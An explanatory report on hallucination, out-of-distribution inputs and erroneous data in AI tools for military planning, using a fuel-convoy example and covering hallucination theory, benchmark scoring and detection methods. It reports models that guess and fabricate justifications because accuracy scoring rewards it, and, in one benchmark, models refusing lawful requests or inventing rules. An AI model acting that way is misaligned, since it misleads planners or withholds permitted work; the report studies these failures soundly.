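# Hallucination, out-of-distribution errors and wrong data in AI tools for military planning

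## What AI planning tools do and three ways they go wrong

AI planning tools are programs that help a military headquarters turn information about a battlefield into a plan. Most are decision-support systems, which gather data and recommend options but leave the decision to a person. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for cases where a human uses an AI system to make a decision, which excludes software that guides a missile to its target or controls a swarm of drones. Its review of mostly American products found tools for awareness (mapping friendly and enemy forces, spotting odd ship movements), planning (resupply, pairing weapons with targets) and prediction (equipment failures, uprisings, the outcome of a battle). Vendors often sell one product for all three purposes. The main output of planning is the course of action (COA), a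 candidate plan that a staff prepares for a commander to compare with others.

Computers have helped with this work for decades. According to *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), the older tools were expert systems, structured workflows and deterministic databases. An expert system applies rules that specialists wrote by hand, and a deterministic database returns the same record for the same query every time. Large language models learn from huge collections of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever text they receive. With them, an officer can now ask a question in plain words and get back a fluent answer or a whole plan.

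Armed forces have adopted these tools quickly. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that AI decision-support systems are now fully integrated into armed conflicts, mainly in planning, targeting and assessing effects. In June 2026 the US defense department, now the Department of War, launched Agent Network, a set of AI programs that scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says the network does not select or strike targets by itself. Agent Network joins the Maven Smart System, the US military's platform for intelligence and targeting. For paperwork, including planning and logistics documents, the department runs GenAI.mil, a separate platform of commercial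 language models. More than 1.7 million of its people have opened the platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*.

### From sensor to order

Armies keep the details of their planning software secret, so one of the fuller public descriptions is of a proposed system that nobody has fielded. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) sets out a design from South Korea's defence ministry, its defence research agency and Inha University, and shows which software does which job. It also notes that few evaluations of complete systems are public.

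Information comes from sensors and reports, such as satellite pictures, drone video, radio traffic and a patrol's written account of a road. In the Korean design, image recognisers (models trained on example pictures to identify what a new picture shows) handle photographs and video, and language-processing models handle speech and text. A language model also extracts the tasks, their purpose and the constraints from the higher headquarters' order. Park and colleagues ask for more precision here than at any other stage, because misreading the mission makes a flawed course of action much more likely.

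Databases hold information that builds up over time, such as terrain, roads, bridges and the usual organisation of enemy units. They run on ordinary software and return whatever someone last entered. The Korean designers think a fairly simple rule-based program is enough for a first survey of the area.

Fusion software then merges all this into one picture, usually a map. In the Korean design, a generative model estimates the positions of enemy units that observers have not found, based on enemy doctrine, terrain and the units already found. Under enemy doctrine, for example, a command post might be on high ground along the main line of attack, and artillery on the far slope of a hill. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. If someone copies an estimated artillery battery into a database without marking it as an estimate, every later step will treat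 it as an observed unit.

Retrieval means giving a language model documents or database records to answer from. Software searches a store for the passages closest in meaning to the user's question and adds them to the text that the model receives. This reduces hallucination, according to *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*. An example from outside planning is Staff Sgt. Star, a US Army chatbot for recruiters. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that it draws on a curated collection of approved procedures.

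The tool can now generate courses of action. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, to do this. They gave it excerpts of doctrine, the mission, a list of every unit's type and position, and a written description of the terrain, which included a river running north to south and the names and coordinates of four bridges. Within seconds the model returned a named plan, a short summary of its strategy and one command for each friendly unit. The US Army still treats the system as experimental. It took COA-GPT to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026).

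Language models share this step with other software. An optimiser searches many combinations for the one that scores best within fixed limits. A prototype artillery planner from Ukraine and NATO appears to work this way. It discards plans that break ballistic, spatial or logistic limits and ranks the rest, according to 24tv.ua's *Україна та НАТО розробили ШІ-моделі для прогнозування ударів БпЛА та планування артилерії*. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, questioned Microsoft's Copilot chatbot about its possible military uses and tried it on some of them. They judged language models well suited to summaries and reports, but thought that logistics, including route planning, would also need other tools. When they repeated one conversation on another day, Copilot's suggestions had changed for no apparent reason. Staffs test a course of action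 by playing it against the enemy's most likely plan, and Park and colleagues note that the simulations for this are still rule-based.

People review the options. *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a US Army handbook for junior leaders, places analysis, comparison and approval between the drafting of courses of action and the final order, so officers have several chances to catch an error. In COA-GPT, the reviewer sees a map with a summary and types corrections, such as an instruction that both aviation units engage the enemy's aviation. This review matters legally because the ICRC holds that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful. It also matters practically because, as the ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) points out, a flawed recommendation does harm only if someone acts on it.

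The order comes last. Park and colleagues' template has five headings: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. None is for the age of the data or the confidence of an estimate, so a unit that receives such an order sees a bridge and a time, but not the doubts a planner may have had about either.

Of these tools, only the language models hallucinate in the strict sense, because only they compose statements. An image recogniser can mistake a moored barge for a bridge, and an optimiser can pick a bad route because someone gave it the wrong speeds. These three kinds of error have different remedies, so it helps to give them separate names.

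### One convoy, three errors

Suppose forty fuel trucks must leave a depot on the west bank of a river tonight and reach a brigade on the east bank by six in the morning. The planning tool has three parts: a database of bridges, a travel-time model trained on five years of convoys, and a language model that retrieves from both and writes the courses of action. One course of action includes the sentence "The convoy crosses at Mill Bridge at 02:10 and reaches the brigade by 04:30," which can be false in three ways.

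Mill Bridge may not exist. In that case, the language model invented a crossing that is neither in the database nor on the river, and gave it an ordinary name and perhaps an ordinary weight limit. This is a hallucination, a statement by a language model that is plausible but false, or unsupported by the material it was given. The statement would still be a hallucination if a Mill Bridge happened to stand there, because nothing in the material supported it. Probasco and colleagues warn that language models assert such things confidently and can also make up justifications for what they recommend.

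Or the bridge may exist, but the travel times may be wrong. The river is in flood, two metres higher than at any time in the five years of convoy records. The travel-time model has learned that high water adds a few minutes, so it adds a few minutes to its estimate. But the approach road is under water, and the trucks don't arrive until nine. The flood is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which means it comes from conditions that differ from those in the data used to train or tune the system. The change in conditions is called a distribution shift. The language model passed on the travel-time model's estimate without inventing anything. Language models can also receive unfamiliar inputs, but this kind of failure can happen without one. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on pictures of Houston would not necessarily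 work well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different. They also note that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Operators can sometimes see that a model is getting worse, but not always.

In the last version the night is dry and the database lists Mill Bridge, with its coordinates and weight limit, but engineers demolished it a year ago and nobody updated the entry. The entry is an erroneous data point, meaning a single record that is false or out of date, whether or not it looks normal. Every program in the chain has worked correctly, but the plan is useless. Wrong records are common in war. Probasco and colleagues note that commanders struggle to get accurate data even about their own forces, since units with poor communications may misreport where they are, and that some adversaries actively deceive.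 The COA-GPT experiment shows how easily a test can miss the problem. Its model accepted a list of four bridges as given, and the list was accurate because it described a custom-made map in the computer game StarCraft II. Such a test can reveal that a model has invented a fifth bridge, but not that a listed bridge no longer exists.

Each error calls for its own check, and a plan can pass two of the checks while failing the third.

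| Check | Invented bridge | Unprecedented flood | Demolished bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace every bridge in the plan to a database record | Caught | Missed: the record exists | Missed: the record exists |
| Compare tonight's conditions with the training data | Missed: the conditions are ordinary | Caught | Missed: the conditions are ordinary |
| Send a patrol or take a new picture of the crossing | Caught | Missed, unless someone also looks at the road | Caught |

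Tracing takes little effort, and software can do much of it. Comparing a case with the training data is possible only if someone has kept that data, or at least a summary of it. Looking at the river catches the most errors, but it takes time, may expose the patrol, and can't be done by a staff for every record in a database. Retrieval helps mainly with the invented bridge. It doesn't help with the demolished one, and may make matters worse by supplying a reference for it. The errors can also occur together. For example, a flood that carries away a bridge overnight makes the travel times unreliable and the database wrong.

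### Why the plans read alike

The sentence about Mill Bridge has the same wording in all three cases, so a reader who has only the plan cannot tell which error it contains, or whether it contains any. The design of some tools makes this harder. Goecks and Waytowich instructed their model to explain why each course of action is feasible and acceptable, so the reviewer gets an argument for feasibility whether or not the bridge exists. *The Machine Staff*, a 2026 War on the Rocks commentary on AI in headquarters, predicts that the problem will grow as models improve, because more coherent output can hide a weak assumption behind persuasive reasoning. This is a forecast, not a measurement, but the mechanism is easy to see. The commentary also notes that a tool that beat human planners in a US Air Force trial used data its vendor had cleaned beforehand.

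A tool can give some warning of possible errors by attaching a confidence figure to each answer. The tool is well calibrated if those figures match the share of answers that prove right, so that nine in ten of the crossings it marks as 90 per cent certain are usable. Calibration holds only on average and in conditions like those in which it was measured, so a flood can make the confidence figure wrong as well as the travel time. The wording of the figure also matters. Probasco and colleagues compare a display that gives a 90 per cent chance of an uprising with one that shows that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators. They prefer the second, which lets the reader ask whether the present case resembles the past ones.

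A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. For the convoy, the right output might be that no record confirms a usable crossing. Models do not reliably abstain when they should. In *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on military decisions, models that lost much of the information about a situation did not consistently become cautious or ask for clarification. Instead, they used the simplest figures still available. Models can also abstain too much. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of models against military doctrine, some models refused lawful requests, while others invented rules to justify an action. The paper suggests a separate program that checks outputs against doctrine, flags uncertainty and passes doubtful cases to a person.

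Evidence about the three errors comes from several kinds of work, each addressing a different question. Theory addresses why a language model states false things and what a detector of unfamiliar inputs could in principle notice. Laboratory tests count errors on questions with known answers. Planning experiments show whether a model copes with an unfamiliar problem, and trials with serving staff show whether expert assessors think the plans would work. Experiments on reviewers measure how often people accept bad advice. Reports from systems in service describe live data and real users, though often in the words of the organisations that run the systems. Case reports, such as those on the strike at Minab in Iran, trace damage back to its cause and can show that an error happened, but not how often such errors occur.

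## Theory: why language models state false things

When a language model plans a convoy route over a bridge that does not exist, it is producing the kind of text its training rewarded. The first stage of training, pretraining, produces a base model that has learned to predict text. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the base model so that it follows instructions, answers helpfully and makes fewer false statements. The reasons false statements arise in pretraining differ from the reasons they survive post-training.

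### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous collection of text. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the sentence. The model writes by adding one token at a time to the text so far.

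This penalty does not measure whether a sentence is true. In reports and histories, the words "the convoy crosses at" nearly always come before a place name and hardly ever before an admission that the writer does not know. A model that predicts such text well must therefore give most of its probability to names. When it has no basis for preferring one name, it spreads that probability over many plausible names and outputs one of them.

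False statements in the training text add to the problem, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model should produce false statements even if its training text contains none. (Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech.) They had to allow for two trivial models that never err, one that answers "I don't know" to everything and one that repeats its training documents word for word. Neither achieves the aim of pretraining, which is to match the language as a whole.

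### The lower bound

Their proof compares writing valid statements with sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Imagine a test made up of sentences about river crossings. Half come from the training text and are true. The other half are false, picked at random with equal chances from all the plausible false sentences. Any language model can take this test. It labels a sentence valid if it gives that sentence a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false sentences, and invalid otherwise. The share of false sentences in the model's own writing then obeys this inequality:

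generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid sentences, and δ (delta) is a measure of poor calibration.

The factor of two comes from the two kinds of sorting mistake. In the first, the model gives a false sentence a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. That is more than twice the sentence's share of the test, which is 1/(2|E|) because the false sentences split half the test equally. In the second, the model gives true sentences probabilities below the threshold. These sentences take up half as much of the test as of the training text. The model generates below-threshold sentences about as often as they occur in the training text, with a gap of at most δ. True sentences can account for only a little of that output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be false.

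As an invented example, suppose a model misclassifies 10 per cent of the items in a test on dates of birth. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two acceptable ones, the right date and "I don't know". If δ is 0.02, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.02, so at least 17 per cent of the model's responses are false.

The first correction, |V|/|E|, is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bridge is open, it cancels the bound, and Kalai and colleagues need a separate theorem for multiple choice. The other correction, δ, is the difference between the share of training text and the share of the model's own output to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, which concerns the probabilities with which a model writes sentences, not the confidence it states to a user. Pretraining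 should keep δ small, because if the two shares differed, scaling the high probabilities up or down would lower the penalty further. Post-training does not have this effect. OpenAI's plots show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a common method of post-training, and less well calibrated after it.

The bound also indicates which errors to expect. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can tell good spelling from bad and rarely misspells. Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, because it processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a person's birthday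 cannot tell the true date from the 364 false ones.

### Facts that appear once

For such arbitrary facts, the singleton rate gives a rough error rate. It is the share of training examples of some kind whose fact appears only once, and it builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose a collection of text mentions bridges 1,000 times, including 200 bridges that it mentions only once. Turing's method estimates a 20 per cent chance that the next mention of a bridge, in new text of the same sort, will concern one that the collection never mentions. A model trained on the collection has no weight limit to recall for that bridge. It has learned that sentences of this kind usually contain a weight limit, so it writes one, and because dozens of values are plausible, it will almost always be wrong.

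Hence the rule of thumb in Kalai and colleagues: if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should err on at least 20 per cent of questions about birthdays. The full statement has corrections of its own:

error ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any of the questions. The inequality holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, provided that each right answer is random, independent of the others and expressible in only one way. The term with N lowers the bound by about 0.015 with 100 million examples, 0.12 with a million and 0.90 with ten thousand. With ten thousand examples and a singleton rate of 20 per cent, the bound is therefore below zero and guarantees no errors. For large N the estimate is close in both directions, because the paper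 also describes a calibrated method whose error rate barely exceeds the singleton rate.

Simulations support this relationship. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns varied the share of facts that appeared only once in a model's training text, and the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with that share. They also weakened the link by giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6 per cent of the training text, which made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations. These controlled simulations were far simpler than the training of a commercial model.

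The argument suggests that in military planning, reliability falls as places and units become more obscure. Capital cities, large rivers and famous divisions appear in thousands of documents. A bridge on a farm road or a maintenance company may appear in one set of council minutes, or in none. The paper's examples of sources that nobody repeats include notes of town meetings. A base model should therefore be right about the capital but often wrong about the farm bridge. Military facts are less random than birthdays, though. A bridge's weight limit depends on its construction and its road, and armies number their units by rules. Such patterns help a model guess better than chance, which weakens the bound, but they also help it invent plausible names for units that don't exist.

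Frequent mention doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of their paper published in *Nature*, discusses references to books and articles. These usually appear on several web pages, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. The paper suggests that a neural network is simply a worse store of titles than a database. The same would hold for the entries in a gazetteer of bridges, which is a good reason to use retrieval. A model given the right record no longer depends on how often the bridge appeared in its training text, but it still does if the search finds no record.

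### Why later training need not cure it

Post-training reduces hallucination, and it works well against popular misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues think it could do much more, and they blame benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Developers choose data, methods and finished models by their benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore gain a point but not lose one, so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but its marking guide could still rank such a reply below an answer containing factual errors.

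This can change how models rank, as it does for two small OpenAI models from 2025. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy alone, but if each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −56 per hundred questions against −5 for GPT-5-mini. When both were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8 per cent correctly and o4-mini 20.2 per cent, so GPT-5-mini had been declining some questions it could answer correctly, along with many it would have got wrong.

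"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes instead that each test question state the penalty for a wrong answer. The instructions give a threshold t, and a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability c can then expect c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. A model that is 70 per cent sure that a bridge will carry loaded fuel trucks would therefore do better to answer if t is 0.5, and to say "I don't know" if t is 0.9.

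| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) The top row shows ordinary benchmark scoring. A staff could choose the threshold according to how the answer will be used. It might accept 0.5 for a list of crossings that a patrol will inspect, and want 0.9 or more for a crossing that goes straight into an order. The rule works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated.

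The *Nature* version tests the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in the second half of 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This precaution reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 0.49 to 0.42, while its score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the precaution. Once the instructions stated the scoring, the precaution improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. Without the precaution, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

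This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage one remedy. It is weaker evidence that such scores are the main reason hallucination persists, because the paper does not compare models trained under different scoring rules. The paper also acknowledges that ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold, but this matters less in a headquarters, where whoever installs the tool could write one into its standing instructions.

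### Signals inside the model

The scoring argument treats a model as a test-taker and does not explain what happens inside the model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that represent recognisable concepts. In conversations with users, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and a name normally also activates a feature for unknown names. When a question concerns a familiar subject, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress these defaults and the model answers. By changing the features, the researchers could make the model decline questions it normally answers, or answer questions it normally declines.

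One real hallucination fits this account. A user asked for a paper by a researcher whose name the model recognized. The familiar name suppressed the default, but the model had no title to recall, so it made one up. A question about the present strength of a well-known brigade could fail in the same way, because the training text mentions the brigade often but does not include its present strength. The Anthropic team published cases where its methods worked and cautioned that the methods often yield no clear explanation, so nobody knows what share of hallucinations arises this way.

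In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten openly available models from five families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their questions either had no known answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information. One of the three question sets had a supporting document removed, which resembles what happens when retrieval misses a record. Before a model wrote anything, the researchers compared the score of its most likely opening for an answer with that of its most likely opening for a refusal. The difference, which they call the commit-abstain margin, correctly indicated whether the model would answer or refuse 97.6 per cent of the time.

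The margin helped predict whether a question had an answer. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one, averaged 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet on average the models leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small part of each model, typically about 5 per cent of its components. Components that promote answering act in the earlier layers, where their effect builds up, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse it. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated wrongful refusals, but amplifying the abstaining components even a thousandfold barely reduced the unsupported answers. A small program that read these components directly outperformed the models' own decisions by 12.2 percentage points.

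The two accounts differ on the starting point. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default unless it recognizes something familiar, while in the ten open models a tendency to answer builds up before any correction occurs. The teams used different models and methods, and either could explain the difference. Both teams found internal signals that an answer is missing, and the models sometimes answered anyway. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than knowledge. That description fits a planning tool whose retrieved documents contain nothing about the bridge, but it fits less well when a model has learned something false from its training text and shows no sign of uncertainty.

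### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several researchers have concluded that language models will always hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala gave a statistical argument in 2024, a forerunner of the bound above. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), their result implies that a calibrated model should generate false statements at least as often as new facts appear in its training text. Xu and colleagues, also in 2024, argued from the limits of computation that there are questions no program can answer correctly, so a program that must answer everything will sometimes be wrong.

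Kalai and colleagues reply that this holds only for base models. They describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. It escapes the bound because it does not imitate the distribution of ordinary text, and does not have to, which makes it badly calibrated in the sense of δ. OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, but that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some real questions have no available answer.

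A system that abstains on every input trivially avoids hallucination, as *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes. The hard problem is to avoid false answers while still guaranteeing answers to a large set of questions, and the paper shows that these two aims conflict. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) finds a related trade-off in an abstract setting, where an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and must produce new valid ones. For some collections of languages, an algorithm can succeed if it may keep making errors at a limited rate, but not if it must eventually stop making them. Raising the permitted rate makes success possible for further collections.

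A lookup program that reports only what is in the bridge database, and otherwise replies that it has no record, cannot invent a crossing, but it also cannot draft a course of action. A headquarters that wants a program to draft new plans has to accept some text that no record supports. Its staff can then require that certain parts of a plan, such as bridges and unit positions, come only from the database.

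The mathematics of the 2024 theorem has also drawn some criticism. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate from the claim about how often it does. The hallucination rate should roughly equal the probability of facts missing from the training text, up to an error term that grows with the size of the collection. Once the collection is large enough relative to the number of statements it lacks, the bound no longer constrains the rate. Kalai and Vempala removed this dependence by adding an assumption about how regularly probability is distributed over unseen facts. Whether real facts about roads and units meet that assumption is an empirical question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 paper, Vempala called that work "entirely theoretical".

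### From theory to a particular tool

None of these results gives the error rate of a planning tool in service. Calculating a singleton rate requires the training text, which suppliers of commercial models seldom release. Even with that text, the bound would describe only the base model. Post-training can push the error rate well below the bound by teaching the model to abstain, but this increases δ, which nobody outside the company can easily measure. Retrieval also changes the error rate, depending on which records the search finds.

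The bound also averages over questions in the proportions in which they occur in the training text, where capitals and famous people come up far more often than farm bridges. A planning staff asks about farm bridges much more often than that, so its error rate could be much higher than the average. Because the bound is only a minimum for the average error rate, a staff can't use it to identify wrong answers or decide whether to trust a particular crossing in an order. To learn how often a tool errs, someone has to ask it the kinds of questions its users will ask and check the answers against records known to be right.

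## Theory and methods: recognising inputs unlike the training data

Testing a tool against known answers shows how often it errs under the test conditions. On the night of the flood, conditions are different, and the staff need a warning before the trucks leave. An out-of-distribution detector is a program meant to provide that warning. It computes a score for each input, such as the current river height or a new photograph, and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold. The score depends only on the input, the model and the training data, because nobody yet knows whether the tool's answer is right.

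### Three ways conditions can change

The flood is a covariate shift, in which conditions change but the rule that links them to the right answer stays the same. Water at that height would have covered the approach road in any earlier year too. Snow on a bridge is also a covariate shift for an image recogniser, because the right label is still "bridge".

A semantic shift occurs when inputs belong to a class that was not in the training data. If engineers lay a floating bridge and the recogniser can choose only between fixed bridge, ferry and ford, every label it can give is wrong. Researchers call such inputs near out-of-distribution when they resemble the known classes, as a floating bridge does, and far out-of-distribution when they do not.

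In a concept shift, the relation between the input and the right answer changes. Suppose enemy drones start to watch the road, so the trucks drive without lights and far apart. The distance, the river height and the number of trucks are the same as on hundreds of earlier nights, but the trip takes twice as long. A detector that checks only inputs cannot detect this change, because the inputs are ordinary. The staff can detect it by comparing predicted arrival times with actual ones, but only after at least one convoy has arrived late.

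### Three scores for a classifier

An image recogniser with K labels computes a number for each label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁ to f_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(f_k) / [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)]

The oldest standard score is the largest of these probabilities. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed treating an input as suspect when even its most likely label has a low probability. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the score as a baseline still hard to beat.

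The probability is misleading if taken at face value. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the classifier assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91 per cent. But real digits usually received higher probabilities, so the score still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. The score was worse at detecting new kinds of input that resembled the training data. For a program trained to label parts of speech in the Wall Street Journal, the AUROC was 0.80 for tweets but only 0.61 for blog posts, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

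The next score uses the recogniser's features, the list of numbers from which it computes the logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied a much older statistical measure to them, the Mahalanobis distance. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of features for the new input, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For a classifier, the program measures the distance to the average of each class and keeps the smallest.

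Two features are enough to show how it works. Let the first be the river's height in metres and the second the past week's rain in centimetres, both measured from their averages, with variances of 1 and 4. If the two vary independently, the formula reduces to dividing each squared value by its variance:

- (3, 0), a river three metres above average after average rain: 3²/1 + 0²/4 = 9
- (0, 3), an average river after three extra centimetres of rain: 0²/1 + 3²/4 = 2.25

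Both points are three units from the average, but the river's height normally varies less than the rainfall, so the high river is more unusual. If both features follow a bell curve, about one ordinary night in 90 has a squared distance of 9 or more, and about one in three has a squared distance of 2.25 or more.

In reality, rivers rise after rain, so the two features are correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.8. If the river is one metre higher than usual after two centimetres more rain than usual, (1, 2), the squared distance is only 1.1. If the river is one metre higher after two centimetres less rain than usual, (1, −2), the squared distance is 10, although neither value is unusual by itself. This combination might mean that someone has opened a dam upstream, and separate limits on height and rainfall would miss it.

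The third score corrects a weakness of the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between logits. The logits 10, 4 and 2 give the top label a probability of 0.997, and so do 5, −1 and −3, although the second input gives less support to every label. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep this information by using the energy:

E(x) = −T × log [exp(f₁/T) + … + exp(f_K/T)]

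T is a constant, usually 1. The energies in the example are −10 and −5. A higher energy suggests a less familiar input. In a real case from the paper, a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar one had softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

### Where to set the threshold

To set a threshold, developers usually score familiar inputs that they kept out of training and choose the value that lets 95 per cent of them pass. In the river example, that value is a squared distance of about 6. This method needs no examples of floods, but it also gives the staff no estimate of how many floods the detector will miss.

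To estimate that, researchers test the detector on inputs they know to be unfamiliar and report the false positive rate at 95 per cent, or FPR95. Its meaning depends on which inputs a paper counts as positives. Liu and colleagues count familiar inputs as positives, so they set the threshold to let 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. In the convoy example, this is the rate of missed floods, and the threshold fixes the rate of false alarms at 5 per cent. If a paper counts unfamiliar inputs as positives, the detector catches 95 per cent of them, and FPR95 is the rate of false alarms.

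Liu and colleagues tested a recogniser trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, on six sets of other images. On average, the softmax score failed to flag 51 per cent of the unfamiliar images, and the energy score failed to flag 33 per cent. Further training with examples of unfamiliar images cut the energy score's average to 3 per cent.

The practical meaning of a 33 per cent rate depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 photographs in a night and ten of them show something unfamiliar. The detector catches about seven of these, but it also flags about 50 of the 990 ordinary photographs, so an analyst has to check about 57 photographs to find the seven unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't account for how rare the unfamiliar cases are.

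### What changes with language models

These scores need averages from the training data, which outsiders cannot compute for most commercial language models. The training text is also so large and varied that few topics are absent from it. Still, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, notes that very large models remain limited by their training data and can be confidently wrong about rare cases.

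Without the training text, researchers often estimate familiarity from the model's own probabilities. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp [−(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)]

N is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Text that the model predicts badly has a higher perplexity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested this substitute on OLMo, whose training text is public. A statement's perplexity correlated strongly with how often its word sequences occurred in that text.

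Perplexity measures how unusual the wording of a text is, so it can miss an unusual situation described in ordinary words. A report that the river stands at nine metres may differ by one word from a hundred reports that it stands at four. A language model may assign it almost the same perplexity as the others, while a simple check of the number against past records would flag it.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, found perplexity unreliable for another reason. They tuned a summarising model on BBC news articles, then tested it on articles from other publishers, stories from Reddit and chat conversations. The model's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles had lower perplexity on the whole than its summaries of BBC articles, so by this measure the unfamiliar articles appeared more familiar. Yet the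 model failed on some of them, and a common fault was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

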